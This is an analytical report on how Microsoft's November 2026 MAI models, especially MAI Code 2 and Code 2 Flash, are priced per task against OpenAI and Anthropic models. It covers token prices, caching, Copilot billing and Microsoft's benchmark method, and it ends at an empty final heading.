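# Microsoft's cost-per-task pricing of its November 2026 MAI models against OpenAI and Anthropic

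## What did Microsoft announce, and what is a cost per task?

Microsoft AI is the division of Microsoft that builds the company's own artificial-intelligence models, which it sells under the name MAI. On 17 November 2026, at Microsoft's Ignite conference in San Francisco, the division's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, presented seven new ones. Microsoft also sells models from two other companies, OpenAI (maker of the GPT series) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), and it advertised the new models mainly as cheaper than theirs. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) makes these claims:

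- MAI Code 2, a model for writing software, reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price.
- MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.
- MAI Code 2 Flash, a smaller coding model, matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20%.
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a security model, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at less than 2% of the cost per task on a test called CyberGymE2E.

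In the coding claims, "price" means the average cost per test task attempted, not a list price. The 5% figure compares costs of about $0.31 for MAI Code 2, which includes a temporary 50% discount, and $6.31 for Opus 5.5, as reported in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026). The 96% figure is the ratio of the models' task completion rates, 63.2% for MAI Code 2 and 65.3% for Opus 5.5.

### The seven models

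MAI Code 2 is the larger of the two coding models. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) recommends it for everyday enterprise work such as deep debugging, changes across several files, and user interfaces. MAI Code 2 Flash is for high-volume chores like explaining code, small edits and routine fixes. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft says it has not yet tuned either model for fundamental science research or very long agent runs.

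Microsoft describes MAI Cyber 2 Flash as a model for defending whole codebases. MAI Image 2.7 generates images from text, and MAI Realtime 1 holds spoken conversations. The purpose of MAI Decision 1.1 is less clear. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) guesses that it suits automation work that needs structured decision logic. Customers can already get MAI Decision 1.1 through Microsoft Foundry, where Microsoft sells access to models.

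Accounts of the seventh model differ. The two candidates are MAI Transcribe 2, which turns audio into text, and MAI Work Flash. MAI Transcribe 2 seems more likely because MAI Work Flash has no product page of its own and runs inside Microsoft's products, but this is an inference. The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) includes transcription among the uses of the new models, and Microsoft AI's website offers MAI Transcribe 2. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026), Microsoft made MAI Work Flash by optimising MAI Code 2 Flash further, and it serves the Microsoft 365 office programs and a data product called Fabric IQ.

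### From tokens to a bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one, and sellers meter use in them. The token price is the charge per million tokens. Most sellers set at least three:

- Input is the text that goes into the model: the request, the files, the results of tools.
- Cached input is text the model has already processed and reuses. It costs a fraction of the input price.
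- Output is the text the model generates, and it usually costs several times as much as input.

Some sellers charge for cache writes as well, meaning the storing of text for later reuse.

A customer can estimate the bill for a single question and answer from the price list, but the bill for an agent is harder to predict. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps: it opens a file, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at the errors and tries again. At each step it rereads its context, which is everything that has accumulated so far. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. One example is GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of the coding assistant sold by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The harness determines which tools the model has and how much text goes into the context, so the same model can run up different bills in different harnesses. The bill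 can also vary with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many tokens the model uses to reason before it acts.

The number of tokens an agent rereads grows faster than the number of steps it takes. Suppose each step adds 3,000 tokens to the context. The agent rereads 3,000 tokens at the second step, 6,000 at the third, and so on, for a total of 3,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 over *n* steps. Over 20 steps it rereads 570,000 tokens, and over 40 steps it rereads 2,340,000, about four times as many. Caching makes each reread token cheap, but a long task has a great many of them.

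To compare agents, developers use benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking the result, for example a bug to repair and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The pass rate is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly. The cost per task is the average bill for one attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached-input price + cache-write tokens × cache-write price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

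Each token count here is an average over all tasks in the benchmark. Dividing the cost per task by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task. If 100 attempts cost $50 in total and 80 succeed, the cost per task is $0.50 and the cost per solved task is $0.625.

A hypothetical example shows why a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. Model A charges half as much as Model B for every kind of token, but it needs 40 steps to Model B's 20. At each step, both models take in 2,500 new tokens and write 500. Neither seller charges for cache writes.

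| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens (input / cached input / output) | $1.00 / $0.10 / $5.00 | $2.00 / $0.20 / $10.00 |
| New input per task | 100,000 tokens, $0.100 | 50,000 tokens, $0.100 |
| Cached input per task | 2,340,000 tokens, $0.234 | 570,000 tokens, $0.114 |
| Output per task | 20,000 tokens, $0.100 | 10,000 tokens, $0.100 |
| Cost per task | $0.434 | $0.314 |
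| Pass rate | 60% | 75% |
| Cost per solved task | $0.72 | $0.42 |

New input and output cost the same for both models, since Model A uses twice as many tokens at half the price. The whole difference in cost per task comes from rereading. Despite its lower list prices, Model A costs 38% more per task, and its lower pass rate raises that to 73% more per solved task.

So Microsoft has a good reason to quote the cost per task for agent work. But the figure depends on more choices than a token price does. A seller that runs its own test picks the tasks, the harness, the reasoning effort and the prices (discounted or not), and changing any of these can greatly change the cost ratio between two models.

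The cost per solved task spreads the cost of failed attempts over the successful ones, which suits a customer with many similar tasks. It does not give the price of completing one particular task, because a model fails some tasks however many times it tries. The figure also leaves out the time someone spends finding out which attempts failed.

### Investor, reseller and rival

Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it sells both companies' models to its customers. In 2026 it began in earnest to sell in-house alternatives alongside them. In April, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) introduced models for transcription, voice and images that were already on sale, and used price as a selling point. Suleyman insisted that nothing was changing with OpenAI and said the partnership would last until at least 2032. Microsoft also offered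 Claude through Foundry, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* quoted him calling the company "a platform of platforms".

A first group of seven models followed in June at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, led by a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1. Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026) presented the launch as a way to reduce reliance on OpenAI and noted that some of the models were variants of the same base models.

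Reducing its own bills was a large part of Microsoft's motive. Suleyman said in June that Microsoft paid Anthropic a great deal of money and that he aimed to reduce and eventually eliminate that expense, according to 楊 (2026), *AI成本大降溫！微軟擴大採用自家模型，科技巨頭策略轉向*. Microsoft got OpenAI's models at a discount, but the discount was due to expire, and Suleyman's team wanted to avoid paying the market price afterward. In July, 楊, drawing on a Bloomberg story, reported that the MAI models handled tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook. That is very little for programs of that size, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, nevertheless called the first results promising,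 and that Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next to get the MAI models.

A cheap in-house model is useful to Microsoft even if no outside customer chooses it, because it can replace a model that Microsoft would otherwise have to pay for. This is some reason to think Microsoft's interest in low running costs is real, but not a reason to trust the particular ratios in the advertisement.

The three roles overlap in GitHub Copilot. GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day. Microsoft's announcement compares its models with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so Copilot customers could already choose newer OpenAI models than those in the comparison on launch day. Microsoft also influences which models they use. Business customers get new models automatically unless an administrator has turned that default off, and Copilot's automatic picker can route a task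 to an in-house model without the user selecting it.

### The earlier coding models

The coding line began in June 2026 with MAI-Code-1-Flash, priced at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Microsoft trained it in the same GitHub Copilot harnesses that customers use and tested it there against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) reports that it had a higher pass rate than Haiku on all four coding benchmarks, including 51.2% to Haiku's 35.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software-engineering tasks. It also used up to 60% fewer tokens on SWE-Bench Verified, a related benchmark.

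Microsoft defends this set-up by arguing that models should be tested in the production harness because developers work there. That seems right for someone who pays for Copilot. The results are a weaker guide for a customer who would run Claude in a different harness, since Microsoft had trained only its own model for the production harness.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash replaced it in August, at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Both prices are about 27% of the earlier ones, which Microsoft rounds to a quarter. The new model also uses 25% fewer tokens to complete a task, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026). Ignoring cached input, a task that used 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.165 with the June model. If both counts fall by a quarter, it costs $0.033 with the August model, a fifth as much. The advertised "quarter of the cost" understates the saving in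 this example because it reflects only the change in token prices.

Microsoft measured larger quality gains in tests than in actual use. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, rose 22%, and performance on tasks in .NET, Microsoft's programming framework, rose 15%. In actual use, return visits rose 9% and code survival (roughly, how much of the model's code developers keep) rose 4%. These are different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to rise by the same amount, but the smallest gain was in code survival, which is what customers pay for.

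By October Microsoft was also offering a compressed version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash that runs on a customer's own machine, preferably one with more than 120 gigabytes of memory. Local use has no token charge, so the formula above gives a cost per task of zero. The formula leaves out what the customer pays for hardware and electricity.

Both were small models for routine work. MAI Code 2 is meant for what GitHub calls "complex, agentic software engineering", so Microsoft compared it with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol instead of Haiku 4.5. Aleinikov reports a promotional price of $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, and even that is more than twice the per-token price of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

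## What do the MAI coding models and their rivals cost per token?

Microsoft's launch post for MAI Code 2 gives no price per token, as TrustList noted, and GitHub referred customers to its general price list for details. A week later, on 24 November, that list still had no row for MAI Code 2 or MAI Code 2 Flash. The only Microsoft coding model on it was MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the small model from August.

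The price figures for MAI Code 2 therefore come from secondary reports. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer with a personal blog, gives a promotional price of $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output through 17 May 2027, six months after the launch, and a list price of $1.00 and $5.00 after that. Dario Fadda's *MAI Code 2* (2026), on the Italian blog Spcnet.it, gives the same end date and the same doubling of the input price, but no output price. Both writers may have drawn on the same Microsoft material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent checks. But TrustList also found a 50% promotional price in Microsoft's post, so the figures are probably right.

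MAI Code 2 Flash has no confirmed token price, but it can be roughly estimated from the costs per task that Fadda repeats from Microsoft, $0.052 for Flash and $0.309 for MAI Code 2. If the two models used the same number of tokens of each kind, Flash's promotional price would be about $0.08 for input and $0.42 for output. The true price could be quite different, because a smaller model can need more tokens for the same task, or stop sooner and use fewer.

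GPT-6.2 Sol, which GitHub added to Copilot on the day of the MAI launch, was also missing from the list on 24 November. OpenAI charges $2 for input and $10 for output on both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, so a natural guess is that GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same. But small version changes sometimes bring new prices. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1 but $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2.

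For the other models, GitHub's list is a first-hand source. GitHub (2026) says it charges the listed API rates, which are the prices developers pay to call a model from their own software, so these figures should also be a fair guide to prices outside Copilot. The table gives prices per million tokens, with a question mark beside any unconfirmed price.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output |
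|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price (secondary reports) | $0.50 | ? | ? | $2.50 |
| MAI Code 2, list price (secondary reports) | $1.00 | ? | ? | $5.00 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.20 | $0.02 | no charge listed | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, up to 272,000 input tokens | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, above 272,000 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
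| GPT-6 Luna, up to 272,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, above 272,000 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 input tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, above 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.625 | $2.50 |

At its promotional price, MAI Code 2 costs 12.5% as much per token as Opus 5.5, for both input and output. At list price, it costs 25% as much. Both ratios are well above Microsoft's "5% of the price", which compares costs per task. If that figure is right, the rest of the difference must come from the number and kind of tokens each model used in Microsoft's test.

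By contrast, MAI Code 2's promotional price per token is 25% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, which is lower than the roughly 40% that Microsoft advertises. Its list price is exactly half of GPT-6.1 Sol's. The heading in Microsoft AI's launch post, "Production quality at less than half the price", would therefore stop being true of token prices against GPT-6.1 Sol when the promotion ends.

MAI Code 2's promotional price per token is five times that of the small models GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5, as long as requests stay short. Even MAI-Code-1.1-Flash costs twice as much as either of them for input and 2.4 times as much for output. Rivals' prices for small models have fallen sharply. Haiku 4.5, which Microsoft chose as its comparison in June, still costs $1.00 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens, ten times the price of Haiku 5.5 and the same as MAI Code 2's list price.

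Some rival models also have temporary discounts. GitHub listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until 1 December 2026, when both prices were due to double. Price comparisons between sellers can therefore go out of date within weeks, even when nobody releases a new model.

### The missing cached-input price

The most important price missing from the table is the cached-input price of MAI Code 2, because agents spend so many of their tokens on rereading. The other models' pricing provides two precedents, with cached input costing a tenth of the input price on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5, and a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.

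If Microsoft kept the August model's ratio of cached to uncached input prices, cached input on MAI Code 2 would cost $0.05 during the promotion and $0.10 at list price. The promotional price would be a quarter of Opus 5.5's, rather than an eighth. The list price, which applies after May 2027, would equal GPT-6.1 Sol's. A ratio of one-twentieth would give MAI Code 2 the same price advantage on cached input as on regular input and output.

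Cache writes matter less. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 1.25 times the input price for them on all four of their models priced in the table. If that charge replaces the ordinary input charge, writing 50,000 tokens to Opus 5.5's cache costs $0.25 instead of $0.20. GitHub lists no cache-write charge for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and MAI Code 2 may well have none either, which would give Microsoft a small advantage.

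### Long-context tiers

GitHub prices some models in two tiers, default and long-context. The Indiana Office of Technology's *Copilot AI Credits*, a guide for state agencies, explains that the higher long-context prices per token apply when a request's input exceeds a set number of tokens. Each step of an agent's work is a new request, so a task can begin on the default tier and move to the long-context tier as the context grows.

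OpenAI doubles the three input-side prices of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna above 272,000 tokens and raises their output prices by 50%. Anthropic multiplies every Haiku 5.5 price by five above 100,000 tokens, which makes its input and output prices equal to MAI Code 2's promotional prices. Opus 5.5 and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash each have a single price tier. Whether MAI Code 2 has a second tier is unconfirmed.

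The 40-step agent from the earlier hypothetical example, whose context grows by 3,000 tokens a step, shows the effect. Suppose that reread text counts toward the threshold, and leave out cache writes:

- With GPT-6 Luna, the input never comes near 272,000 tokens, and the task costs about $0.043.
- With Haiku 5.5, the input passes 100,000 tokens at step 34. The first 33 steps cost about $0.032 and the last seven about $0.055, for a total of about $0.088.

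The task costs twice as much with Haiku 5.5, even though the default prices and token counts are identical. This could partly explain why Haiku 5.5 cost four times as much per task as GPT-6 Luna in Microsoft's own test ($0.319 against $0.080, according to Fadda), though Haiku may also have used more tokens. A customer can avoid much of the extra cost by starting a fresh session before the context gets too long, but a test that runs every task to its end without doing so doesn't reflect that saving.

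### Copilot credits and plans

Copilot was the place to get both MAI coding models at launch, so its billing rules determine how token prices turn into a bill. GitHub began charging for Copilot by the token on 1 June 2026, saying that Copilot had grown from an in-editor assistant into a platform for long, multi-step agent sessions and that the new charges follow actual use. GitHub converts token costs into AI credits, each worth one cent. Code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types, use no credits on paid plans.

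MAI Code 2 Flash comes with every Copilot plan, including Free and Student, but MAI Code 2 comes only with the plans in this table. The figures for individuals are from GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, and those for organisations are from the Indiana Office of Technology.

| Plan | Price per month | AI credits per month |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | 1,500 |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 |
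| Copilot Max | $100 | 20,000 |
| Copilot Business | $19 per seat | 1,900 per seat |
| Copilot Enterprise | $39 per seat | 3,900 per seat |

Organisations pool the credits of all their seats. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, and further use costs one cent per credit unless the customer has set a budget that stops it. On the individual plans, GitHub may change part of the allowance, called the "flex allotment", as model prices change. This part is a third of the credits on Pro and half on Max.

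Some subscribers with annual Pro and Pro+ plans still have GitHub's older billing system, which counts premium requests and applies a multiplier for each model. GitHub (2026) set the multiplier for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at 0.25 in August, so four requests to that model count as one premium request. The token price does not directly affect these subscribers' bills. Fadda describes the billing of the new MAI models in terms of premium requests, but GitHub's launch notice lists them under usage-based billing and gives no multiplier.

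### The price of one session

The Indiana guide treats a session with 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens as typical agent work. The next table shows what that session costs at the default tier. The last column adds the 570,000 cached tokens that the 20-step agent in the earlier example rereads. The MAI Code 2 figure in that column is based on an assumed cached-input price of a tenth of the input price.

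| Model | Session | AI credits | Sessions per 1,900 credits | Session with rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.05 | 5 | 380 | about $0.08 |
| MAI Code 2, list price | $0.10 | 10 | 190 | about $0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.20 | 20 | 95 | about $0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | 1 | 1,900 | about $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | 40 | 47 | about $0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | 1 | 1,900 | about $0.02 |

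The session would also cost $0.20 with GPT-6.2 Sol if OpenAI kept its prices the same. With MAI Code 2 Flash, it would cost a little under $0.01, based on the rough estimate above.

Under this assumption, rereading narrows Microsoft's advantage because Anthropic discounts cached input more steeply. Without rereading, a session with MAI Code 2 at its promotional price costs 12.5% as much as one with Opus 5.5. With rereading, it costs about 15% as much. So if both models do the same amount of work in the same number of steps, longer sessions move the ratio further above 5%.

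The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. Real models differ, so the table shows only the effect of list prices, which is already large. The Indiana guide calculates that the same session costs $1.00 with Claude Fable 5, a hundred times its cost with GPT-6 Luna. It calls the choice of model the biggest lever for controlling costs and recommends steering developers toward the cheaper categories.

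Customers cannot choose the model for Copilot code reviews. Copilot picks it automatically and GitHub does not disclose which one it used, so customers cannot check whether a cheaper MAI model did the review. GitHub estimates that a review costs an average of $0.25 at the lowest effort level, $1.50 at the middle level and $10 at the highest, plus a charge for the computers that run it.

The monthly allowance also affects how much a customer saves by switching. A Business seat costs $19 and includes $19 in credits, so the monthly bill for a single seat is $19 or the value of the tokens used, whichever is greater. Someone who runs 40 of these sessions a month with Opus 5.5 uses 1,600 credits and pays $19. Switching to MAI Code 2 saves nothing, because unused credits expire. At 100 sessions, the bill is $40 with Opus 5.5 and $19 with MAI Code 2, a saving of about half. The MAI Code 2 bill falls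 to an eighth of the Opus 5.5 bill only at 380 or more sessions a month. In an organisation, this threshold applies to the average across all pooled seats, so a few heavy users may not be enough to reach it.

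## How did Microsoft arrive at its cost-per-task figures?

MAI Code 2's token prices are about an eighth of Claude Opus 5.5's. Microsoft puts the model's cost per task even lower, at 5% of Opus 5.5's, because of differences in token use in a test that Microsoft ran itself. Microsoft published the dollar results but not the token counts, so outsiders can only estimate how much of each saving comes from price and how much from token use.

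### The test

Secondary accounts of Microsoft's notes on the method agree on most of the steps:

1. Microsoft chose four coding benchmarks for MAI Code 2 and its two rivals: DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode v1.1. It said it had picked practical, everyday tests that best reflect how people use Copilot, according to 송 (2026), in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2*. For MAI Code 2 Flash and its rivals it used only the first three, according to 吴丽 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 모델*.
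2. It ran the models as agents in GitHub Copilot CLI, on an internal test platform that Aleinikov calls MSBench. It turned off subagents, which are extra copies of a model that take over parts of a task.
3. It set every model to maximum reasoning effort.
4. It converted token use into dollars, with its own models at the 50% promotional price.
5. It averaged the pass rates and the costs over the benchmarks.

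The accounts differ on how many of the benchmarks ran in Copilot CLI. TrustList says they all did, but 송 mentions only three. If there was an exception, it was probably FrontierCode v1.1, the benchmark missing from the Flash average. A quarter of MAI Code 2's average would then come from a different set-up, which may have used a different number of tokens.

The average pass rates give each benchmark equal weight, however many tasks it contains. Aleinikov's four scores for MAI Code 2 add up to 252.9, and a quarter of that is 63.2, the published average. The same calculation works for Opus 5.5. Microsoft probably averaged the costs in the same way, but it has not published the cost on each benchmark. It presumably used ordinary list prices for the rivals' tokens.

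### From dollars to percentages

Fadda gives all six task costs. The third column of this table is the Microsoft model's cost divided by the rival's.

| Model | Cost per task | Microsoft model's cost as a share | Share Microsoft advertises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.309 | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | 40.6% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | 4.9% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | $0.052 | | |
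| GPT-6 Luna | $0.080 | 65.0% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.319 | 16.3% | 20% |

A cost of 4.9% is a saving of about 95%. These figures are costs per attempt, but using the cost per solved task changes the comparison little for the larger models, because their pass rates are so close. Dividing by the average pass rates gives about $0.49 per solved task for MAI Code 2, $1.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $9.66 for Opus 5.5, so MAI Code 2 costs 41% as much as Sol and 5.1% as much as Opus. MAI Code 2 Flash had a higher pass rate than both of its rivals, so its relative cost falls to 59% of Luna's and 14% of Haiku's.

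The advertised 20% for Haiku 5.5 doesn't match the task costs and understates the saving Microsoft measured. Microsoft AI gives no reason for the mismatch. Cost per solved task gives 14% and list prices would give about 33%, so neither explains it. Microsoft may have averaged the ratios from the three benchmarks instead of dividing one average cost by the other, but it would be a coincidence if the two methods agreed on exactly 65% for Luna and disagreed for Haiku. The reported $0.319 could also be an error, since a Haiku cost of $0.26 would fit. Microsoft most likely rounded generously to "a fifth".

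### How much is price, and how much is token use?

MAI Code 2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 all charge five times as much for output as for input. Leaving caching aside for the moment, one output token therefore costs the same as five input tokens on any of them, and dividing a model's cost per task by its input price gives its token use in input-token equivalents:

- MAI Code 2: $0.309 at $0.50 per million, or about 618,000
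- GPT-6.1 Sol: $0.761 at $2 per million, or about 380,000
- Claude Opus 5.5: $6.306 at $4 per million, or about 1,577,000

On this estimate, MAI Code 2 used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Sol. Its token price is a quarter of Sol's, and 25% × 1.6 gives the advertised 40% of Sol's cost per task. The saving comes entirely from the lower token price, and the extra tokens reduce it.

Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much per token as Microsoft's model and used about 2.6 times as many tokens, so its bill is about 20 times as large. Price is the bigger factor, but if both models had used the same number of tokens, Microsoft could have advertised its cost as 12.5% of Opus's, not 5%.

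Cached input could change these estimates, because agents reread so much. In one example from *Pricing Reference*, the documentation for the Copilot bill tracker copilot-session-usage, 85% of tokens come from the cache. MAI Code 2's cached-input price is unconfirmed. If it is a twentieth of the input price, as it is for Sol and Opus 5.5, the estimates stay the same. If it is a tenth, as it is for Microsoft's August model, MAI Code 2's price advantage shrinks as the share of cached input grows, and more of its saving has to come from using fewer tokens.

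The next table assumes a tenth. It uses the 20-step and 40-step agents from the earlier examples and assumes that each pair of models has the same mix of new input, cached input and output.

| Mix of tokens | MAI Code 2's price as a share of Sol's | MAI Code 2's token use relative to Sol's | MAI Code 2's price as a share of Opus 5.5's | Opus 5.5's token use relative to MAI Code 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
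| No cached input | 25% | 1.6 times | 12.5% | 2.6 times |
| 20-step agent | 31% | 1.3 times | 15% | 3.1 times |
| 40-step agent | 34% | 1.2 times | 17% | 3.5 times |
| Cached input only | 50% | 0.8 times | 25% | 5.1 times |

The last row is a limit that no real task reaches. For realistic mixes, MAI Code 2 probably used somewhat more tokens than Sol, and Opus 5.5 roughly three times as many as MAI Code 2. The table leaves out cache-write charges. If only the rivals charge for cache writes, the estimates move back toward the first row. For the 20-step agent, MAI Code 2 would then have used about 1.5 times as many tokens as Sol, and Opus 5.5 about 2.8 times as many as MAI Code 2.

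Models also differ in their mix of input and output tokens. A model that takes many short steps rereads more input, and one that reasons at length writes more output. Without Microsoft's token counts, readers can't separate these effects.

An outside ranking gives some support for the cost gap Microsoft found between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the *Models Engineering Index*, which compares models' cost and token use on engineering tasks, Opus 5.5 costs about nine times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol and uses about six times as many tokens. In Microsoft's test, Opus 5.5 cost about eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The tasks and the Sol versions differ, but Microsoft's platform doesn't seem to have created the gap. The index doesn't include any MAI models, so it can't be used to check Microsoft's cost figures for them.

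### Equal token prices, unequal bills

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same base prices, as Willison also notes, but Haiku cost four times as much per task in Microsoft's test.

The two bills alone don't show whether Haiku used more tokens than Luna, because some Haiku requests may have been charged at a higher rate. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists a price five times as high for Haiku requests above 100,000 input tokens. Suppose that Luna stayed below its long-context threshold. If Haiku did too, it used four times as many tokens as Luna, which is the more obvious explanation. If every Haiku request was above 100,000 input tokens, Haiku used only 0.8 times as many.

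The truth is probably in between. In the *Models Engineering Index*, Haiku costs 6.4 times as much as Luna and uses 2.6 times as many tokens, so it costs about 2.4 times as much per token. The higher price tier or a different mix of tokens could explain that. If Haiku also used 2.6 times as many tokens in Microsoft's test, it cost about 1.5 times as much per token there.

The same calculation is less certain for MAI Code 2 Flash. 송, citing a site called Fello AI, reports that Flash's token price is about a tenth of MAI Code 2's. That would be about $0.05 for input and $0.25 for output during the promotion, half the base price of Luna and Haiku. Since Flash's cost per task was 65% of Luna's, it would have used about 1.3 times as many tokens as Luna and about 1.7 times as many as MAI Code 2, although the averages for the two MAI models cover different sets of benchmarks. The reported token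 price is lower than the earlier estimate of $0.08 and $0.42, which assumed that both MAI models used the same number of tokens.

### Does Copilot favour Microsoft's models?

Microsoft tested every model in Copilot, a harness that its subsidiary makes. This could distort the comparison, because Copilot could make rival models perform worse than they do in their makers' own harnesses, or make MAI models perform better than they would in other harnesses.

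There is good evidence against the first. In July 2026, GitHub published *Evaluating performance and efficiency of the GitHub Copilot agentic harness across models and tasks*, which compares Copilot CLI with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex CLI. GitHub ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in both Copilot CLI and Codex CLI. It used five benchmarks, including 500 bug fixes in open-source Python projects and an internal set of tasks in Windows. In the main comparison, each model ran at medium reasoning effort with the same context size and prompt limits in both harnesses.

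Pass rates went slightly up or down depending on the model and benchmark, and GitHub said the differences were within normal variation between runs. Copilot CLI used fewer tokens with both Claude models on all five benchmarks. With the two GPT models, it used fewer tokens on four benchmarks but 7% and 4% more on the Python bug fixes. In a closer study of TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Copilot CLI never cost more per task than the other harness with the same model.

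GitHub has an interest in this result, and it reported the best of five runs on the smaller benchmarks, which raises every score. The models it tested are also older than those in Microsoft's November test. Still, the token results for Claude are consistent. If they carry over to Opus 5.5, its $6.31 bill would have been no smaller in Claude Code.

GitHub's study did not include any MAI model, so it can't show whether Microsoft's models have an advantage when they run in Microsoft's own tools. There is some reason to expect one, because Microsoft AI said it had optimised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the August model, across hundreds of thousands of reinforcement-learning environments in GitHub Copilot. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks successfully, so the model learns to work with the tools used in training. Microsoft very likely trained MAI Code 2 in a similar way.

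A model working with familiar tools makes fewer failed calls and finishes in fewer steps, so it rereads less context. In the earlier example, where each step adds 3,000 tokens to the context, cutting the number of steps by 10%, from 40 to 36, reduces reread tokens by 19%. A customer using a different harness may not get this saving.

Running MAI Code 2 in a harness Microsoft doesn't control would settle the matter. TrustList reports that Microsoft plans to offer the model in OpenCode and Kilo, two other coding tools, but that Microsoft has given no dates.

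### Does maximum effort inflate the rivals' bills?

Each developer decides how much its model reasons at maximum effort, so setting every model to maximum does not hold the amount of reasoning constant. At that setting, one model might double its token use for a small gain in quality, while another barely changes.

Token use at maximum effort can outweigh a price cut. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that a task cost 20% more on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%, and GitHub's list shows no change in the other prices, so the increase must have come from more tokens.

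*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports a more favourable claim from Anthropic, that typical workloads cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the model uses fewer tokens. But Anthropic also cut the cached-input price by 60% and the other prices by 20%. For the 20-step agent, those cuts alone lower the bill by 35%, so the model would need to use only about 8% fewer tokens to reach 40%. A token saving that small would not make Opus 5.5 cheap to run, and "typical workloads" may not use maximum effort.

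Microsoft's own models also ran at maximum effort, which presumably raised their costs too. The setting would therefore increase the ratio only if it raised Opus 5.5's cost proportionally more. Opus 5.5 would very likely still cost more at lower settings, since GitHub found that at medium effort Claude Opus had the highest pass rate at a higher cost, while GPT models were the best value.

The size of the premium could still change a lot. If a lower setting halved Opus 5.5's token use while MAI Code 2 stayed at maximum, Opus would cost about $3.15 per task, and MAI Code 2 would cost 10% as much instead of 5%. Opus's pass rate might fall by a few points, and a drop of about two would bring it down to MAI Code 2's level. A fairer test would run each model at several settings and compare costs at the same pass rate. Microsoft published results for only one setting, which is good for showing what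 each model can do but poor for finding the cheapest way to get a given quality.

### What Microsoft has not published

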